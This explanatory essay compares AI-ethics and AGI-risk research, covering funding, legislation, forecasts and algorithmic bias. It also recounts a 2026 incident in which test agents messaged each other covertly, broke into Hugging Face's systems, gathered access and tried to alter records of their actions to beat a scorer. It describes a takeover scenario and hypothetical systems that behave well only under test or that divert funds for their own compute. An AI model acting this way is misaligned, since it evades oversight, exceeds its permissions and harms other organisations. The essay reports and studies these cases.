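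In June, participants in every group also thought that immediate harms from AI were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. They may have got this view from the news. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), journalists focus more than academic researchers do on tangible harms such as misinformation.

A short survey experiment can't show much about budgets or laws. Participants answered soon after reading five headlines, which is very different from following months of coverage. They could also rate both dangers at 9 out of 10, whereas a foundation that spends money on one has less left for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites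 Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the opposing view, that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Häggström explains why attention to extinction risk could either reduce or increase attention to present harms. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 20 of them on extinction and 80 on present harms. If the total is fixed, 20 more articles on extinction mean 20 fewer on present harms. But the articles on extinction might convince editors that AI matters. The total could then rise to 150, with 40 on extinction and 110 on present harms, and the extra articles would take space from some unrelated subject.

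Häggström cites two early attempts to find out whether attention to extinction risk reduces or increases attention to present harms. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in 2023, after the two open letters about AGI. But ChatGPT was spreading at the same time and could have increased attention and resources for all AI issues. Friedrich found that people who first thought about AI safety became more supportive of action on AI ethics, but his survey had only 82 participants.

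### The argument, step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the charge into a form that people can check. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.) In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
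3. It lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

Another premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument succeeds if they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would be a distraction.

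Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Companies also take present harms seriously when their brand is at stake. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which Google's chief executive called "unacceptable".

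Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention to one kind of harm always takes attention away from another, though they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias and abuse out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They conclude that the claim that extinction risk distracts from present harms is largely unsupported.

This is a fair verdict on the argument they reconstructed, but a critic may have a simpler one in mind. An official who spends a year setting up tests for bioweapons cannot spend that year on the software that accuses parents of benefit fraud, regardless of what any executive wanted. Several of their examples also show only that present harms received some attention, but the critics' complaint is that those harms should have received more.

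Swoboda and colleagues also examine two arguments that work on extinction risk is unnecessary. The first is that AI could destroy humanity only with the help of ordinary human failings, such as carelessness and weak regulation, which are worth correcting anyway. They reply that someone would still have to study the catastrophic scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The second is that people will have plenty of chances to intervene. Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer, for example, is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can intervene before a superintelligence exists, but doubt that they could afterwards, because it could manipulate whoever was meant to switch it off.

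### Where the money and the people go

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of work on AGI risk. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures exclude biosecurity, which received more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

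The nearest equivalent on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced the coalition in 2025, with funding to cover five years. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

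Fairness research probably gets only a small part of the $500 million, because the coalition's priorities are democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the first pooled grants totalled $8 million and went to 12 organisations, whose work includes journalism and workers' rights. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million in grants for community projects in education, labour and the arts.

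Other funders also support work on AGI risk. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts $350 million from Longview Philanthropy in 2026 and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, though many of its figures are guesses. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs an alignment fund that has reached £27 million with help from companies and philanthropists. The totals, however, leave out ordinary university budgets, which pay for a good deal of fairness research.

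The categories also overlap. Humanity AI's "security" category covers driverless cars and automated lending decisions. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* includes $2 million for the AI Now Institute's work on national security. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call offering $10–30 million for work on AI's risks and benefits for health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries.

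A tenfold gap in funding does not show that anyone diverted money from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving's main donors funded malaria nets before they funded AI safety. If they had never heard of superintelligence, they would most likely have given the money to other global health charities, and Coefficient Giving says its spending on global health is growing too. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which fairness researchers have relied on, have continued to fund work on present harms.

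The funding gap might still matter, because an organisation with ten times the money can employ ten times as many people to brief journalists, answer government consultations and sit on committees. Fairness researchers could lose influence this way even if they kept all their grants.

Talent may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages the organisations it funds to pay higher salaries, which could attract people who would otherwise have audited hiring software. Nobody seems to have counted such people, and Coefficient Giving's own examples suggest that recruits come from mathematics and AI companies instead. It gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and it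 hopes that staff at AI companies will leave to start projects.

### What legislators did

The European Union's AI Act addresses both kinds of harm. The Commission's 2021 proposal, which predated ChatGPT, concentrated on uses such as hiring and credit scoring, for which it required developers to check their data for bias. Legislators later required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The version adopted in 2024 kept the rules on hiring and credit, so in this case concern about powerful models led to new rules without displacing the earlier ones.

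California's SB 1047, by contrast, addressed only catastrophe. It would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against disasters, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes it as aimed largely at hypothesised existential risks. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, while signing several bills on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence that politicians had not forgotten present harms. It is weaker evidence of attention to discrimination, because banning fake videos does not help someone rejected by a scoring system. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that also concentrates on catastrophe and makes large developers publish their safety plans.

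The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park is a better example for the critics. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally take up global problems, just as climate summits put warming ahead of air pollution. Their answer assumes that countries can deal with present harms at home. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* points to misinformation in Kenya, and Kenyan legislators have little power over companies in California. The same article reports that Britain's House of Lords sided with the critics, calling fears for human existence exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers.

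In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which was a loss for both groups. This supports Häggström's view that they are natural allies against people who want as little regulation as possible. But they have not always acted as allies. In a public debate in June 2023, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, joined Yann LeCun, who opposes such regulation, in arguing, against Bengio and Tegmark, that AI poses no existential threat.

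### Does attention to bias crowd out preparation for catastrophe?

Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected each side to accuse the other of taking all the attention. From the safety side he found little more than a snide remark by Yudkowsky and a statement by Hinton that superhuman AI is a more serious threat than discrimination. The safety researchers he talks to hardly ever complain about what ethicists work on, but they resent being told to keep quiet. Häggström leans towards safety, so what he hears from these colleagues may make them seem more reasonable than they are.

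The complaint is still worth taking seriously. Concern about more ordinary systems gave Newsom a reason to veto SB 1047, a measure against catastrophe. He objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might do just as much damage. He also worried about burdening California's companies, which may have mattered more to him. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the 2023 *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. On that principle, telling people to stop discussing extinction could itself be dangerous.

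There is little direct evidence that attention to bias draws attention away from extinction risk. In Friedrich's small survey, people who thought about bias first were no less worried about safety. Hoes and Gilardi's data could provide a much better test, because one group read only about immediate harms, but the regressions in their article cover only the extinction headlines. It is also hard to argue in 2026 that work on bias is taking money from AGI-risk research, since the main funder of that research is short of staff to give its money away.

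Häggström thinks the dispute depends on whether the risk is real. Meredith Whittaker called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, the billion dollars is wasted even if none of it would otherwise have gone to fairness research. But if the risk is real, diverting some money and attention from present harms might be justified.

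## What counts as evidence of a risk?

The two groups struggle to settle whether the risk of extinction is real, partly because they accept different kinds of evidence. FAccT researchers mostly start from something that has already happened, and they audit a system, read the files, or listen to the people it harmed. AGI-risk researchers use such evidence when they can get it, but they also use forecasts, theoretical arguments such as Omohundro's, and tests of what a model could do if nobody stopped it.

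Documented harm is useful evidence mainly because other people can check it. Barenstein, for example, found a mistake ProPublica had made with the COMPAS data. Nobody can check the claim by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* points out that there is no empirical method for calculating such a number. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for trusting the claim because it came from someone who builds AI, and reports Emily Bender's objection to how the news media decide who counts as an expert. Building language models doesn't teach people much about how governments or economies would respond to them.

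Predictions about AI's effects on society also have a poor record. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) notes that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which has not happened on the scale they feared. "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot seems to feed someone's delusions, surprised most observers.

The best defence of the other standard is that a clean record is weak evidence against the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose AI has a 1% chance each year of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of getting through ten years safely is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Someone who thinks the risk is zero also expects ten safe years, so neither side would learn much from them. Researchers can't study a large sample of extinctions the way ProPublica studied more than 6,000 defendants.

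Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* quotes Oren Etzioni, who was still a sceptic in September 2026, as saying that he would worry far more about an escaped virus killing millions than about an escaped AI doing so. Precedent supports him, since viruses have killed millions, but any new kind of danger lacks a precedent the first time it occurs.

Each standard has failed outside AI. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after someone breathes in the fibres. An inspector counting cases in the shipyards of the 1940s would have found almost none. Doctors did not firmly establish the link until 1960, by which time the workers had already inhaled fibres that could not be removed.

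The opposite failure happened in 1976, after a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the American government vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The epidemic never came, but several hundred of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the campaign.

When waiting could be irreversible, acting early makes sense if it requires little sacrifice. A worldwide halt to AI research would require substantial sacrifice, and ignoring that because the imagined disaster is so large comes close to the mistake in Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, someone gives a stranger money because the stranger's very improbable claim involves enormous stakes.

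### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people can prepare for serious dangers from AI without betting on superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they use the title to mean that AI is a tool now, that it will probably remain one for the foreseeable future, and that people should treat it as one. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

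Their first premise is that AI will change society slowly, over decades, however fast the models improve. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slower process of adopting those products and reorganising work around them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses programming as his example. Researchers invent language models, a company builds a code editor on top of one, a few individuals use it to make simple apps, and eventually software might be tailored to each person. Delays arise at every stage. He adds that tests of a model don't show whether products based on it are useful.

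The second premise is that people will stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They argue that AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, so companies, regulators and users have many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on a machine's power also lie outside the machine, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, a drug that a program designed in a minute would still have to go through a clinical trial.

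The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recommends resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that it can absorb whatever goes wrong. The paper contrasts this with keeping powerful models in a few hands, which it calls brittle because the approach fails as soon as one model gets out. It also warns that policymakers who neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

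This position combines both standards of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to prepare for a disaster that has never happened, but they want the reasons to come from the history of technology and from known weaknesses. They cite a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about what AI would look like in 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he was mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects, as he has conceded.

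Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The group answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It denies that advanced AI would spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that people could control a superintelligent AI without aligning it. Its last two objections concern evidence. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to put "speculative" risks in a separate, less urgent category and to postpone preparing for risks that are not immediate.

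The group has a point about speculative risks, because a risk that people know little about could still be large. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe only what they see as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe could agree with them about the median and be just as worried. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that resilience is insurance against the other outcomes. The disagreement is then about whether ordinary defences would hold against a machine that is looking for ways around them.

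Slow adoption is also less reassuring about crime, because a hacker can start using a new program right away, while a hospital may take years to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this and rely on resilience to deal with misuse, but they admit that many readers who accept their economic argument are unconvinced about safety.

Another critic, oliviahelens, suspects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but people who have spent their careers warning of a danger can also become attached to the belief that it is real.

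FAccT researchers can use much of the argument. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend each other's work, stresses that the argument does not apply to laws against the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. But the word "normal" bothers some people who oppose AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, contrasts the word with the title of the same pair's previous book, *AI Snake Oil*.

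### How far the forecasts diverge

People can at least check forecasts of AI's abilities once the forecast date arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey from April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

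People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median would fall in the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the project said its timelines had shortened slightly again. The project uses "AGI" for a later stage, when AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

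One of its methods is simple enough to do by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.04, roughly the lowest figure he considers plausible, the date moves to spring 2030. Even an error this large in the present speed-up changes the forecast by less than two years, as long as growth stays exponential, which is the assumption a sceptic would question.

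In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | A system on sale beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens by 2100 |
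| AI Futures Project, automated coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, in April), if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test, a reading-comprehension test and a maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes a harder Turing test and exams in many subjects, writes programs, and assembles a model car with a robot | October 2032 |

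The Metaculus date for general AI is nearly two decades earlier than the panel's, even though only the Metaculus definition requires a robot. Part of the gap must be because passing exams and assembling a model car are easier than beating good professionals in every office job at a reasonable price. But the forecasters also disagree about what will happen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

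Forecasters who expected slower progress already appear to have underestimated it on one question. The panel predicted how long a software task AI could finish with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The experts' median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that a model from Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

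Forecasters who expect fast progress have also made mistakes. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress is running at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group sees no sign of this. Such detail makes mistakes easier to find, and Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, defends it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely.

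80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also warns that people who are good at predicting next year's news may not be good at predicting something unprecedented decades away. These dates, like those in Etzioni's 2016 survey, are not estimates of danger.

### What the agents did in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.) The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests.

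According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company tested how well models could attack software to learn what safeguards to use. It ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its customers get. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, got onto the internet and looked for help with their tasks.

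OpenAI asked outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers, but according to Wijk and colleagues they already had a way to generate them.

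AGI-risk researchers can fairly claim to have predicted this sort of behaviour. The score was a proxy objective, like the output of Wiener's bottle factory. The agents also collected passwords and access useful for many purposes, as Omohundro had expected of goal-seeking machines, and some tried to alter the records of what they had done. But these attempts were aimed at the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), a short summary of the investigation, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents refused to take part.

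The incident doesn't meet the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began stopping the tests the same day. By then the agents had been active for eleven days and had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI was able to stop the tests but learned too late that it needed to, as Wiener had feared. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

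A FAccT researcher would probably ask first what OpenAI had done. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in July did not know how serious this was. OpenAI also found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the setup it uses for ChatGPT. It says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI produced these figures afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well its safeguards would have worked. An alarm would also have caught the agents without changing what they were trying to do.

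The incident gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because most of the remedies are ordinary measures outside the model, such as better isolation and faster alarms. But it fits poorly with their claim that risks arise when someone deploys AI, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, and it harmed another company during a test. They could reply that running tens of thousands of agents is a kind of deployment. If so, regulators who want to oversee deployment need to look inside laboratories long before a product goes on sale.

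Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled its research, and eventually gain real power over governments and armies that depended on its systems.

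The evidence supports only the beginning of this story, that the agents could cooperate on a large scale and break through several companies' defences. Nobody has shown that they could keep their access while people were trying to remove them, or that control of a software company would lead to control of an army. Cotra says her 50% is a feeling about distance, and there is no agreed scale for measuring that distance. One commenter on her post asked whether "rogue agency" was the right description of a system that was trying very hard to finish its task.

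Cotra also says this could be the last clear warning, because later agents may be better at hiding what they do. She may be right, but that possibility makes her view hard to test. If the next two years pass without incident, sceptics will say the danger has passed, and she could say the agents have learned to hide.

Better investigations would help, since this one left out the questions that matter most for extinction risk. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though the investigators say it made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. The investigators also had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol,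 one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that its output was deceptive.

LessWrong commenters on the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants more, with outsiders tracing such behaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, whereas its team had six days at OpenAI.

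## Are algorithmic bias and loss of control one problem or two?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to work out how an automatic scorer judged them. Ten years earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had described this kind of problem using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot learns by trying things and receiving a numerical reward when they go well. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its vision instead of cleaning.

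The paper appeared in June 2016, a month after ProPublica's report on COMPAS, and did a lot to set the agenda for technical safety research. Dario Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. He and his co-authors, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, in which a designer has some task in mind and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. They listed five problems, each of which resembles an older worry about AGI:

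| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Older worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | A machine turns the solar system into a calculator because its goal mentions nothing else |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | A machine seizes control of its own reward, known as "wireheading" |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, because nobody has time to check every decision | People think too slowly to supervise a superintelligence |
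| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | A machine's first mistake is one that nobody survives to correct |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor by methods it learned in an office | A machine shares its trainers' goals only in the situations they checked |

The link is best documented for side effects and reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues credit earlier discussion of "low impact agents" to Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute and cite MIRI on wireheading. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature in ordinary machine learning, so AGI-risk researchers can't claim to have discovered them. The paper's acknowledgements are further evidence of the link. Amodei and colleagues thank Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, and the Future of Life Institute paid for part of Paul Christiano's work. But Amodei and colleagues also wanted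 some distance from Bostrom's scenarios, which they thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" strongly supports work on fairness and privacy but sets both aside as a different class of problem. Near the end, the paper lists related topics, including how to make sure that machine-learning systems don't discriminate, for which it cites six works, one of them on disparate impact in hiring. Amodei and colleagues expected a "fruitful intersection" between such topics and their own, but left it to others to find.

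### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A good example of that intersection comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

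Obermeyer and colleagues examined a hospital where software gave every patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to a doctor for consideration. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

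The reason was that the software predicted how much a patient would cost, and its developers treated cost as a measure of need. In the whole sample, Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions and $8,442 a year in costs, while white patients averaged 1.2 and $7,540. That is about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients, though the comparison is crude because some conditions are much worse than others. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* also reports that more of the spending on Black patients went to things like emergency visits for complications of diabetes.

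Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A FAccT researcher would describe this as discrimination. A neutral-looking rule gave Black patients less help than equally sick white ones, much as Duke Power's tests kept Black workers out of better jobs. This description identifies who lost out and why, and gives them grounds for a complaint. But it can lead to the wrong fix. If the hospital lowered the cut-off for Black patients but kept ranking everyone by cost, it could still pass over very ill people of any race who rarely saw a doctor. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* therefore describes the decisive problem as a "misalignment between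 target and proxy" rather than model bias in the conventional sense.

An AGI-risk researcher would say that the developers specified the wrong objective. They wanted to find need but had the software predict cost, which is the mistake Wiener had warned about. In the terms of *Concrete Problems*, the software would have failed even with perfect learning and unlimited data. This description suggests a sensible repair, which is to predict illness instead. But the description leaves out that the errors were systematic. If cost had merely been a noisy measure of need, the errors would have fallen on everyone about equally. Instead they fell on Black patients, because those patients had received less care in the past. An engineer who didn't know that history would have had little reason to distrust cost. *Representational Veracity* points out that a conventional check would have approved cost as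 a reliable measure.

In medicine, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this failure "label bias", a name that fits both descriptions. It tells developers to ask whether the thing they are predicting is an appropriate proxy for what patients need.

The two groups share this problem, and greater technical skill does not lessen it, but each group also worries about other things. Loss of control requires a system that searches for ways to exploit its objective and has some ability to resist correction. The health software did no such searching, and its owners were free to choose another objective. An agent told to cut a hospital's costs, by contrast, might discover that patients cost least when they can't get an appointment, and might hide this from the managers. Fairness research also includes problems unrelated to proxies. COMPAS exposed a conflict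 between definitions of fairness that would remain even if arrests were a perfect record of crime.

### An obedient landlord's assistant and a system that recognises tests

Suppose a landlord uses a chatbot to answer enquiries and tells it to put off anyone who sounds foreign. It politely tells people with foreign names that the flat has been taken, and never reveals the real reason. The chatbot is doing what the landlord wants. By the definition in *Concrete Problems*, this is not an accident, because the landlord intended the harm. If the chatbot were better aligned with the landlord, it would turn more people away.

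Raji and Dobbe (2024) make a related objection from the FAccT side in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They argue that the five problems assume a benevolent designer, whereas people who control a system sometimes knowingly choose goals that hurt people with less power. They also examine accidents that seem to fit the list. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's managers could check on operators but rarely did, and a better-designed reward for the software would not have changed that.

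AGI-risk researchers can reply that alignment may mean alignment with society, which forbids what the landlord is doing. This reply works where the law is good. But in a town where most people share the landlord's prejudice, the chatbot would be aligned with both its operator and the town, and would still be unjust. Researchers could instead define alignment as doing what is morally right, but then the word covers all of ethics and no longer names a technical problem.

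The opposite case is a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Amodei and colleagues proposed catching bad behaviour with "trip wires", loopholes that developers deliberately leave open and monitor. They acknowledged that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and do its harm elsewhere. Suppose an AI system that handles a company's payments behaves properly in every test but otherwise diverts small sums to rent computers for its own use. An auditor who compared its treatment of Black and white customers, or of men and women, would find no discrimination, yet the system would be unsafe in the way AGI-risk researchers fear.

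FAccT researchers could fairly answer that their field also covers accountability and transparency, and that a system that hides its conduct is neither accountable nor transparent. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and clean their exhaust properly only during them. This came to light after outsiders measured the cars' emissions on the road, and FAccT researchers have long asked for similar independent access. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the deception into the software, and somebody could go to prison for it. The company that trained the payments system might be as surprised as its customers to learn what the system was doing. Fairness researchers rarely consider this possibility, and it is a large part of why AGI-risk researchers think their subject is separate.

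### Training on human preferences

One common method serves both groups' purposes. A language model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict with a score how people would judge each answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* that the method is useful because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they could write one.

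The same training can discourage a chatbot from insulting people and from explaining how to make a bomb. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that both behaviors come from what was in the text that models learned from.

The method also raises the question of whose preferences count. In its usual form, if two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model's predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

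1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Suppose 100 people compare a plain reply with one that includes a joke about an ethnic minority. Eighty prefer the joke. The other twenty, most of whom belong to the minority, find it insulting. A reward model trained on these comparisons has to score the joke about 1.39 points higher to predict an 80% chance that someone prefers it. A language model that only maximises the score will tell the joke every time, and the twenty objections have no effect on what it does. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

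Hiring more raters wouldn't help if the proportions stayed the same. The developer could give extra weight to the people the joke is about, but would first have to decide who they are and how much weight is fair. In practice, the company that hires the raters and writes their instructions makes most of these decisions. Raji and Dobbe want the people a system affects to help set its safety requirements and to have meaningful ways to dissent. Many of the people affected never see the conversation. For example, a landlord may give the highest rating to a letter that frightens a tenant into leaving, and the tenant isn't asked to rate it.

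AGI-risk researchers worry more that the raters will not be able to tell what is good. *Concrete Problems* already discussed a robot that is rewarded when the user seems happy with the office, so it can earn the reward by pushing the mess under a rug. One proposed remedy is debate, in which a model defends its answer against another copy of itself while a person judges. Researchers test such methods where a model knows more than the supervisor but less than some expert. For example, a layperson might supervise a model's legal advice, and a lawyer would then check the result. Such a test could show that the layperson got the advice he wanted, but not whether the advice was fair to the other party.

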